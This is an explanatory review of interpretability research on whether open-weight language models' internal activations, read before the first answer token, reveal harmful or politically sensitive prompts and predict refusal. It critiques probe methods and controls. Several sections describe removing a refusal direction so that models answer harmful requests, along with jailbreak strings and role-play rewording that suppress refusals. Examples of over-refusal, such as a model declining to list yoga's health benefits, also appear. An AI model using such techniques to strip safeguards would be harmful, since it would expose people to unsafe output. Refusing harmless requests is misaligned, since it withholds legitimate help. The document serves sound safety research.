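# What the internal states of open-weight language models reveal about sensitive and refused topics before they answer

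## What can be read from a model before it answers?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It processes a user's whole question, then produces an answer one small piece at a time. Researchers who have a copy of the model can record its internal numbers after it has processed the question but before it produces the first word, and try to interpret them. Many have studied whether these numbers differ when the question concerns a crime, a weapon or a censored event, and whether the difference can be used to predict a refusal.

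Outsiders can make such recordings only on open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Most of the published evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which fit on a single graphics card. For almost all of these findings, it is unknown whether they hold in models many times larger.

### From the prompt to the first token

Models handle text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives vocabulary sizes for two older open-weight models, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and over 250,000 for BLOOM.

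For each token of the prompt the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. In symbols,

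$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one token position after $\ell$ layers and $F_\ell$ is whatever the next layer adds. The value of this vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, so a recording of a single position after every layer holds some 131,000 numbers, none of which comes with a label.

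After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, explains that a chatbot continues a sequence of tokens, just as models not trained for conversation do. To produce a conversation this way, the software wraps the user's words in a chat template. A marker opens the user's turn, the words follow, and closing tokens end the user's turn and open the assistant's. In the Qwen chat models, the closing tokens, which the user never sees, are an end-of-turn marker, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the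 word "assistant" and another line break.

The closing tokens that follow an instruction look like punctuation, but they affect whether a model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave harmful instructions to three chat models of seven and eight billion parameters, once with the closing tokens and once without. Llama 3 8B refused 96.0 per cent of the instructions with the tokens and 58.9 per cent without them, and the other two models' refusal rates fell by 15 to 17 percentage points. Part of the processing that leads to a refusal evidently happens while the model reads these tokens.

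The last closing token is the final token of the prompt, immediately before the first token of the answer. Most readings in this field come from this position. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the activation there as the only state from which the model can produce the next token.

The activation at the final prompt position cannot contain any of the answer's text, because the model computes it before the answer exists. This holds even if someone records the activation afterwards, because attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. If the model is given the prompt together with a finished 500-word answer, the activation at that position is the same, apart from rounding. Causal attention also makes this position attractive to read, because it is the only one in the prompt that draws on all the others.

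The activation makes some answers more likely than others, because the model computes the probabilities for the first token directly from it. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that activations also encode plans for later tokens. However, chatbots commonly draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same activation can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in another. Experimenters often remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token. The prompt then determines the answer, but the model still needs a further pass for each token, and each token it writes influences the ones after it.

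Once the model has written "I'm sorry", a readout can pick up those words and appear to predict refusal well. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, avoid this by reading the final prompt position. This also takes less compute, because it needs one pass through the model instead of the several hundred needed for a long answer.

None of this is possible through a chat window or a paid API, which return text and at most some of the output probabilities. *What do your logits know?* (2026) therefore treats the final logits as easier to access than the residual stream. Someone with the weights on their own machine can use a few lines of code to copy any activation as the model computes it, or to change it and let the computation continue. Developers can do the same with their own closed models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*,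 for example, reports readings from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. Outsiders cannot repeat those readings on the same model, which is a serious drawback for claims about a model's internal states.

### How models learn to refuse, and what researchers ask them

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model has no particular habit of refusing requests. It learns to refuse later, during post-training, when developers show it conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and turns down harmful ones, and adjust its parameters to make such replies more probable. Many developers also use preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better-rated of two answers.

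Post-training changes a model's internal state as well as the wording of its replies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a trained assistant with its base model and found that, after post-training, signs of concern about safety appear in the internal state while the model is still processing the user's message. The state at the final prompt position may therefore contain more than the phrase the model will use to refuse.

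A large share of refusals open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", so researchers commonly count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list of these. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, note that this method can miscount, because a model sometimes opens with such a phrase and then supplies the harmful content anyway. They also estimate how likely a model is to refuse before it answers, by adding up the probabilities of the tokens with which that model tends to begin its refusals. For Llama 3, they use only the token "I". This estimate needs only the model's output probabilities, so it is a natural baseline for any method that predicts refusal from internal states.

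A sensitive prompt is one on a harmful or restricted subject, and researchers decide for each study which prompts qualify. The largest group is harmful requests, such as those Arditi and colleagues took from public collections, which ask for help with phishing, burglary or a computer virus. A smaller group concerns politically restricted subjects, on which a government limits what a developer's model may tell its users. The standard example for models made in China is the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Questions about these subjects may be innocent, so "harmful" is the wrong word for them.

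Researchers compare these prompts with harmless controls. The easiest controls to find are everyday instructions, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. But these differ from a request for burglary instructions in subject, vocabulary and tone as well as harm, and a readout could depend on any of those differences. A stricter control uses alarming words in a harmless request, such as "How to kill the lights in my room?" from Zhao and colleagues. Models sometimes wrongly refuse these requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Prosvirnin and colleagues draw all their controls from two collections of this kind, XSTest and OKTest, and compare them with 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

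### Three ways to turn an activation into a reading

A readout is any procedure that turns an activation into a score, a label or a list of words. The simplest takes two groups of prompts, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and the method goes by the name of difference of means. Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The harmful mean is (4, 1), the harmless mean is (1, 2), and the difference is

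$$r = (4,1) - (1,2) = (3,-1)$$

Researchers score a prompt by multiplying each number in its activation by the corresponding number in the direction, then adding the products. The first harmful prompt scores 3·3 − 1·1 = 8 and the second scores 14. The harmless prompts score 2 and 0. Any cut-off between 2 and 8 separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and a new prompt can be scored the same way. Researchers often divide the direction by its length first, which rescales the scores without changing their order. The arithmetic is the same in a real model, but with thousands of numbers instead of two. Arditi and colleagues compute their averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

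A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but it learns the weights from labeled activations. A training procedure searches for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. The model's own parameters don't change. On the four toy activations, weights of (1, 0) and an offset of −2 would give the harmful prompts scores of 1 and 3 and the harmless ones −1 and −1. This probe ignores the second number in each activation and the difference of means uses it, yet both separate the groups without error. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which direction the model itself relies on, or whether it relies on either.

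Probes can also fit their training prompts perfectly when the labels are random. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can always separate 256 points in general position, however they are labeled. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that a probe works, and it has to be tested on prompts it has not seen. Even if it does well on those, Belrose and colleagues warn that it may have learned to use features that play no part in the model's performance. And because someone has to choose the labels beforehand, a probe for harmfulness can't detect anything else the activation may hold.

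Projection onto the vocabulary needs no labels at all. The model already owns a table that converts its final vector into scores for words, and the logit lens applies this table too early, to the activation of an intermediate layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model performs before its final step. The logit lens sets the later layers' contributions to zero, so it shows what the model would predict from $h_\ell$ alone. Suppose the toy model has no rescaling and a vocabulary of two words, with the row (1, 0) for "Sorry" and (0, 1) for "Sure". The harmful activation (3, 1) then gives the scores 3 and 1, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88 for "Sorry". The harmless activation (1, 3) gives 0.88 for "Sure", and (1, 1) gives an even split.

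The logit lens is appealing because it gives its readings in words, but its reliability depends on the layer and the model. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is informative in the last third of the layers but often yields gibberish in the early ones, where the residual stream is not yet in a format that the unembedding matrix can decode. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and one small OPT model, the top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. The more recent Jacobian lens instead corrects for the average effect that an activation has on present and later output.

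### Scoring the readings

Readouts score prompts on different scales, so to compare them researchers mostly report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sensitive prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen control. For example, if three sensitive prompts score 5, 3 and 2 and three controls score 4, 1 and 1, the prompt with 5 scores higher than all three controls, and the prompts with 3 and 2 each score higher than two. The sensitive prompt therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78. A tied pair would usually count as half.

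Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 1 means that every sensitive prompt ranks above every control, and a value well below 0.5 means that the readout tends to rank controls above sensitive prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues chose this measure because it depends only on the ranking, so it can be compared across models of different depth and vocabulary. It does not provide a cut-off for practical use. In the example, a cut-off between 1 and 2 catches all three sensitive prompts but also flags one control, while a cut-off between 4 and 5 flags no controls but misses two of the three sensitive prompts.

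### Sensitive, refused, or the cause of the refusal

A readout with a high AUC may be detecting that the prompt is sensitive or that the model is about to refuse. These are hard to tell apart because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. In either case, a high AUC does not show that the signal causes the refusal.

The six scores above can show the difference between detecting sensitive prompts and predicting refusal. Suppose the control that scored 4 was the question about killing the lights, and the model refused it by mistake, along with all three sensitive prompts. The refused prompts then have scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the answered ones both have 1, so the refused prompt scores higher in all eight pairs. The same scores that reached only 0.78 for detecting sensitive prompts predict refusal perfectly in this example.

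The informative prompts are therefore harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers, perhaps because of a jailbreak (a wording designed to get past the refusal). Many experiments leave these out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), which treats the activation just before the reply as the model's "decision state", compares harmful prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered. It deliberately excludes the other cases to get a clean contrast. This is a sensible way to find candidate features of refusal, but whatever separates the two groups could equally be tracking harm, and more data of the same kind would not settle which it tracks.

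Whether the signal causes the refusal is a question for experiments in which somebody changes the activation and watches the behaviour. Ablation removes a direction. With $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length one, it replaces each activation $h$ by

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h)$$

which subtracts exactly the part of $h$ that lies along the direction. In the toy model the harmful activation (3, 1) becomes (0.6, 1.8), the harmless (1, 1) becomes (0.4, 1.2), and all four prompts now score 0 on the old readout. If a model stops refusing after such an operation, the direction was contributing something that refusal needed. Activation steering does the reverse and adds the direction to the activations. Adding (3, −1) to the harmless mean (1, 2) gives (4, 1), the harmful mean. If harmless requests then meet with refusals, pushing the activations along this direction is enough to produce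 one.

Arditi and colleagues both added and removed a refusal direction in chat models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, an unusually wide range for this field. A model with damaged activations may stop refusing only because it has become incoherent, which would not be evidence about refusal. They therefore compared each model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without the direction, and rejected any direction whose removal changed those probabilities by more than a small amount.

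## How well do linear readouts separate harmful prompts and predict refusal?

In published experiments, linear readouts separate harmful prompts from everyday ones almost perfectly, often with 99 per cent accuracy on unseen prompts. It is much less clear how well they predict refusal, because these experiments usually label prompts by type and not by how the model responded.

### A direction that controls refusal

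Much of this work builds on Arditi and colleagues, who looked for a refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). For each model, they computed a difference of means at every layer and every closing token of the chat template. For a model with 32 layers and five closing tokens, this produces 160 candidate directions, from which they had to select one.

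The researchers chose among the candidate directions by their effect on refusals, rather than by how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts. They tried removing and adding each candidate on a small set of held-out prompts, and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals the most, provided that adding it also made the model refuse harmless requests. They left out the last layers because a direction close to the output may represent little more than the word "I", with which many refusals begin. Removing such a direction would only stop the model from producing that word.

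They then tested the chosen directions on new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions and rarely refused 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction made the models refuse fewer harmful instructions and give answers that a separate classifier rated as unsafe. The size of this effect varied between model families and, for Llama 2, with the system prompt. The models also refused harmless requests when the direction was added. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

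The altered models otherwise performed much as before. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 per cent before the change. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA. That test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

These tests are good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but they don't show what it represents. If a model refuses because it registers danger, removing the danger signal would stop the refusals and adding it would cause them, which is what the tests found. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and allow that it could represent harm or danger. The yoga answer fits that reading, since the model gave danger as its reason. But models also learn in post-training to justify refusals this way, so the wording is weak evidence.

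### Accuracy layer by layer

Arditi and colleagues selected their directions for their effect on the answer. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) tested how well, and how early, activations separate two kinds of prompt. They trained a linear probe at the final prompt position after every layer of three open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen3Guard is an odd choice for a study of refusal because its developers trained it to judge whether text is safe, not to hold a conversation.

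The harmful prompts came from five public collections, including AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. If one set contained questions and the other commands, a probe could separate them by phrasing alone, so Collu and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts from each set in the style of the other. A harmful question beginning "How can I" became a command beginning "Identify a way to", and a command to identify a song became a question about songs. This gave 4,982 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. They also grouped prompts of similar meaning and put each group entirely in either the training or the test data, so that a probe could not score well by recognising near-copies.

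| Model | Layers | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 10 | Best in first half | After last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 88.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% (layer 10) | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | 36 | 89.0% | 90.2% | 97.3% | 99.2% (layer 17) | 99.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 64 | 88.2% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.5% (layer 32) | 98.8% |

These are the linear probes' accuracies on the test prompts, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. After one layer, the probes label almost nine in ten prompts correctly. By then, the final position has received information from the rest of the prompt only once, so much of this early accuracy probably comes from vocabulary and subject matter, although only stricter controls could show how much. Accuracy rises above 99 per cent within the first half of each model and stays near that level to the end.

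The peak accuracies matter less than the rise across layers. The test set holds about 1,500 prompts, so 99.3 per cent accuracy means about ten mistakes, and the best and worst of the three peaks differ by about five prompts. Collu and colleagues also found the peaks by comparing layers on the test set itself, so they treat the peaks as a description of these data, not a forecast for new prompts. Small non-linear networks peaked at practically the same accuracy as the linear probes. Whatever distinguishes the two groups of prompts, a weighted sum is enough to tell them apart in both the 27-billion-parameter model and the two small ones.

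Collu and colleagues' labels do not record whether the tested models refused, although they present this result as evidence that refusal can be predicted before the answer. A prompt counts as "refusable" if it came from a harmful collection and passed a filter. They gave the harmful prompts to one unnamed language model and dropped those that it did not refuse. A second model acted as judge, but under the instructions they print, it was to decide whether a prompt violates usage policies, not whether a reply is a refusal. The rewritten prompts were produced after the filter and got their label from the instruction to write something illicit. They must make up over a quarter of the final 4,982, since the five collections supplied at most 3,620 harmful prompts.

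All three tested models therefore share one set of labels, although, as Collu and colleagues point out, models differ in what they refuse. If Llama answered a prompt labeled refusable, a probe that correctly predicted this would be marked wrong, so the table measures how well activations separate everyday instructions from prompts taken from harmful collections.

### Checking the claims for small non-linear probes

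Liu, He and colleagues make larger claims in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They tested seven open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and report up to 99 per cent accuracy before generation. They also built a detector that combines several layers. According to their summary, it misses half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals do and stays more than 94 per cent accurate on adversarial prompts, which are worded to slip past a filter. Their detailed results support weaker versions of these claims.

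Each probe is a small nonlinear network with 100 hidden units, trained on the activations of one layer. The detector combines the activations of five to eight layers, and the paper describes it in one place as logistic regression, which is linear, and in another as a small network. Combining layers makes sense because different changes of wording disrupt probes on different layers. When a harmful text followed a sentence describing it as fictional, probes on the early layers of Qwen3 4B still detected it, but probes on the final layers mostly missed it.

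The training data matter more than the probe's shape. The 1,000 harmful examples are captions derived from explicit images, and the 1,000 harmless ones are short descriptions of home life written by a language model instructed to convey warmth, comfort or happiness. The accompanying *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) confirms this. Neither group consists of requests for help with a crime, and a chat model has little reason to refuse a caption. A probe trained on these examples learns to distinguish sexual content from cosy domestic scenes, and may not work on other kinds of harm.

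On Qwen3 4B, the probes could barely separate the two groups before the first layer but separated them well immediately after it. The poor separation before the first layer is expected, because attention has not yet carried any information from the rest of the prompt to the last position. The strong result after one layer is similar to the 89 per cent that Collu and colleagues found at the same depth, and again suggests that the probes rely largely on fairly simple properties of the text.

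The 99 per cent figure is the best result on a single test set. Liu and colleagues tested the detector with six models on three adversarial sets, SneakyPrompt, I2P and MMA, all of which come from research on image generators. The eighteen results range from 88.0 to 99.5 per cent and average about 95. Fifteen exceed 94, so "over 94 per cent" fairly describes the average but not every result. On a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, which is closer to what chat models face, accuracy was 91 per cent.

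Those six models each have at most eight billion parameters. Liu and colleagues state that accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter model, but they give detailed figures only for the computing time and storage it needed, so others can check the evidence for detection only up to eight billion parameters.

Accuracy also overstates how well the detector catches harmful prompts. The detector raised no false alarms on the three adversarial sets, so all its errors there were missed harmful prompts. On I2P, the detector for Qwen2.5 7B was 88 per cent accurate but missed 24 per cent of the harmful prompts. For Qwen3 4B, the AUC on I2P was 1.00, but the detector still missed 15 per cent of the harmful prompts because its cut-off was too high.

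The detector did poorly on a fourth test set, Labelled, which mixes tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic text. Its accuracy of about 84 per cent is no better than flagging every item would achieve, because the published precision and recall imply that about 84 per cent of the items are harmful. The detector for Qwen3 4B did flag nearly everything, including 99.96 per cent of the harmful items and almost all the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.60, not far above chance. Labelled is the most varied of the four sets and the least like the training captions, so this failure is probably a better guide to performance on new material than the successes on image prompts.

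The figures support the claim that the detector halves misses, but the baseline is the model's own safety ratings rather than its refusals. Liu and colleagues asked each model to rate the safety of a prompt from 0 to 100 and counted ratings below 50 as detections. Misses fell by about half or more in nearly every comparison on the adversarial sets. With Qwen3 4B on SneakyPrompt, for example, they fell from 31.5 to 17.0 per cent. This is evidence that a trained detector can extract more from the activations than the model's ratings reveal. A model may well refuse a request it would rate as safe, or answer one it would rate as unsafe, so the comparison does not show how the detector would fare against actual refusals.

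Liu and colleagues also offer some support for reading the final position. When they instead averaged activations over all of a prompt's tokens, accuracy on SneakyPrompt dropped by about 60 percentage points, to 33 per cent. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that the averaged version had learned something about the training captions that led to wrong answers on new prompts. The other positions may still hold information about harm.

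### Why a harm score says little about refusal

Probes for harmfulness and refusal can use the same activations and training procedure, but they need different labels. Someone labels each prompt for harmfulness, and that label is the same for every model. To get refusal labels, researchers have to run the model under test on every prompt and record whether it refused. Neither Collu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this.

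On standard datasets, the labels for harm and refusal nearly coincide, because models refuse almost all the blatantly harmful requests in collections such as AdvBench and almost none of the harmless instructions in Alpaca. Suppose a model refuses 480 of 500 prompts from AdvBench and 10 of 500 from Alpaca. A probe that detects harm without error would mispredict refusal only on the 30 prompts where the labels differ, so it would reach 97 per cent accuracy even if it captures nothing about refusal beyond its link with harm.

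The same reasoning gives a general limit. If the two labels differ on a share $d$ of the prompts, then a probe's accuracy against one label can differ from its accuracy against the other by at most $d$:

$$|A_{\text{harm}} - A_{\text{refusal}}| \le d$$

With $d$ = 0.03, a probe that is 99 per cent accurate for harm must be at least 96 per cent accurate for refusal on the same prompts, whether it tracks harm or refusal. Retraining it on refusals would change only 3 per cent of the labels and would probably produce much the same probe. Collu and colleagues could find $d$ for each of their models by running the model on the test prompts and counting refusals. A small $d$ would justify their claim about predicting refusal on these prompts, but we still would not know how the probe behaves on over-refused questions or jailbreaks, where predicting refusal would be useful.

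None of the three studies contains many such cases with a record of what the model did. Arditi and colleagues used their first-token estimate of refusal to drop harmful prompts that a model was likely to answer, and harmless ones it was likely to refuse, from their validation and test sets. This makes sense for their experiment, since they can't observe the loss of a refusal on a prompt the model would have answered anyway, but it pushes $d$ towards zero. Collu and colleagues dropped the harmful prompts that their filter model answered. Their test set may still include some that the three tested models answer, but these aren't labelled, and Alpaca contains few harmless prompts that a model would refuse.

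The test sets of Liu and colleagues probably include many harmful prompts that a chat model would answer, since most of them target image generators. The paper does not list which prompts the models refused. It reports that rewording prompts, for instance as role-play, reduced refusals by 41 per cent, while the performance of mid-layer probes fell by only 6 per cent. If that holds, the probes were detecting something that remains when the model stops refusing. But the paper does not break down the refusals behind the 41 per cent by model or prompt, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure is.

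The clearest case where a prompt is harmful but the model doesn't refuse it comes from a side experiment by Arditi and colleagues on Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and appended a string of characters that tends to stop it from refusing. Without the string, the activations at the final prompt position pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With it, they did so about as little as for harmless instructions, while a random string of the same length made little difference. The requests were as harmful as before, so here the readout followed the model's behaviour rather than the content of the prompt. But the experiment covers only one string and one very small model, and the result has another possible explanation. The attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted from the instruction to the appended string. The model may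 have stopped refusing because less of the harmful content reached the final position, in which case a readout for harm would have fallen too.

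## When does a clean separation show more than a difference of topic?

A probe can be accurate because it detects harm or because it detects something else, such as the prompts' phrasing, length or the collection they came from. If it has few training prompts, it can fit even random labels, so it may not have found any meaningful difference.

### Why a linear probe can fit any labels

Suppose someone records an activation of 4,096 numbers for each of 48 prompts and writes these activations as the rows of a matrix $X$. A column $y$ holds the labels, +1 for each sensitive prompt and −1 for each control. A probe with weights $w$ reproduces every label exactly if

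$$Xw = y$$

This is a system of 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. As long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the 48-by-48 matrix $XX^\top$ has an inverse, and

$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

solves the system, since multiplying by $X$ gives back $y$. The argument makes no assumption about $y$. It works for all $2^{48}$ ways of labelling the prompts, about 281 trillion, and nearly all of those are nonsense.

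The same thing happens with just two prompts and three activations per prompt. Suppose the activations are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Probe weights of (1, −1, 0) give the prompts scores of 1 and −1, and weights of (1, 1, 0) give both a score of 1. Reversing the signs of the weights produces the other two labellings, so the probe can fit all four, whatever the prompts are about.

### Null probes and held-out topics

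*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) demonstrates the problem on real models. It uses 24 prompts on six subjects that are politically sensitive in China (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID) and 24 controls on other subjects. Frank trained linear probes on the last-token activations of nine open-weight models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters. The probes labelled all 48 prompts correctly at every layer tested.

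Frank then trained the same kind of probe on pairs of subjects that nobody censors: food against technology, science against history, and geography against music, with eight prompts per subject. In Qwen3 8B, these probes also scored 100 per cent at all 12 layers tested. Frank also shuffled the labels of the political prompts 200 times and retrained the probe, which still scored 100 per cent from the third layer onwards. A perfect score on the political prompts therefore does not show that the probe detects censorship.

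All these scores come from the same prompts the probes were trained on. Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the prompts into several parts, called folds, then training on all but one and testing on the one left out. With six folds, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent, which is chance, while those trained on the true labels scored between 73 and 100 per cent across eight models, so they had evidently learned something that carries over to new prompts. But a probe that separates food prompts from technology prompts would very likely pass this test too, and Frank reports only its training accuracy.

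In a harder test, Frank trained probes on five of the six political subjects and their controls, then tested them on the sixth, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising words specific to one subject, such as Tiananmen. Average accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 93.8 to 100 per cent. Frank concludes that the models represent a general concept of political sensitivity.

That conclusion goes beyond the data, because all the sensitive prompts concern China and the controls do not. A probe that had learned to recognise Chinese subject matter would also do well on the held-out topic. The score of 99.0 per cent for Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, fits this simpler explanation, since Microsoft has little reason to train a model to treat these subjects as forbidden. Harmless questions about Chinese rivers or cooking would make better controls, because a probe that flagged them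 too would be detecting Chinese subject matter.

The paper's stated folds range from two prompts for Hong Kong to eight for Tiananmen, and they add up to 24 prompts instead of 48. The real folds appear to have been twice as large. The published accuracies of 94 and 81 per cent on Tiananmen correspond to 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, and are impossible with eight prompts. If so, the lowest averages, for GLM-4 9B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, represent only three or four mistakes in 48 prompts. A difference of four prompts is too small to support Frank's explanation that GLM-Z1 scored 100 per cent, higher than the related GLM-4, because of its additional training in reasoning.

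Frank also chose each model's best layer after seeing the cross-validation results. The paper also gives averages over a band of middle and later layers fixed in advance. These are close to the best-layer results for six of the eight models, but GLM-4 falls from 94.8 to 78.8 per cent and Phi-4-mini from 99.0 to 83.3. The paper lists Qwen3.5 9B as having 16 layers but reports its best result at layer 24. Because the paper has a single author and contains errors like this, the held-out figures are worth recomputing from the published code and data before relying on them. The null-probe results are more reliable, because the algebra predicts them.

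Frank generalises from these tests to rank evidence from probes in four levels. The weakest evidence is that a probe separates its own training prompts. Success on a held-out category is stronger, and an intervention on the probed direction that changes the model's behaviour is stronger still. The strongest evidence comes from analysing how the model fails after the intervention, for instance whether it answers accurately or invents facts, because this helps show what the direction contained.

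By this standard, the direction that Arditi and colleagues removed and added reaches the third level. Collu and colleagues tested their probes on unseen prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, so their result falls between the two lowest levels. The ranking is useful, but it leaves out the choice of controls. Frank's own held-out test meets the second level's requirement, yet it cannot distinguish political sensitivity from a mention of China.

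### Control tasks and selectivity

Frank's null probes resemble an older method that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with this control task, so a probe can only solve it by memorising which tag belongs to which word. The selectivity of the probe is the difference between the two accuracies:

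$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real task}} - A_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn random tags nearly as well as real ones.

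Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which would make memorising easier there. Small differences in probe accuracy between layers, such as those Collu and colleagues report for refusal, may have a similar explanation.

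To adapt the method for whole prompts, researchers have to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as a topic or a source collection. Words recur in the test data, so a probe can reuse the tags it memorised, but a prompt normally appears only once. If each prompt has its own random label, even a probe that memorises well can't predict the labels of new prompts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes that predict whether a state taken from a model's chain of reasoning will help it solve a task. Success depends partly on where in the chain the state comes from, so a probe could score above chance using position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real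 labels had a higher AUC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position. The equivalent control for harmfulness would be to shuffle labels within each topic, which requires topics that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

A probe can have low selectivity without being especially powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume the activations contain nothing about the random tags. But activations do contain the word's identity, which determines its tag. A probe might therefore do well on the control task simply because word identity is easy to read.

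### What each kind of control prompt rules out

Shuffled labels rule out memorisation. Only well-chosen control prompts can rule out topic, wording and the other differences that a probe may have learned.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, with 25 in each of ten categories. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some are figures of speech, and others place violence in a video game or ask about historical events. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made by slightly editing these prompts. For example, killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes killing a person. All the prompts are single-sentence questions in English.

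Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced a similar dataset, OKTest, in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They collected over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions containing them, and checked the results by hand. The dataset has 300 test questions and 50 more held in reserve, but no harmful counterparts. Harmful prompts have to come from elsewhere, so a probe may distinguish GPT-4's style from that of other writers rather than safe questions from harmful ones.

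The same problem can arise with XSTest if researchers use only the safe half, as Prosvirnin and colleagues do. Their controls make it hard for a readout to separate the two sets by alarming words alone, but these prompts still differ from the StrongREJECT requests in source and may differ in length and phrasing. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026), which uses a similar protocol, leaves out OKTest because it was not publicly retrievable, so its only controls are XSTest prompts. Comparing the safe and unsafe halves of XSTest would remove most of these differences.

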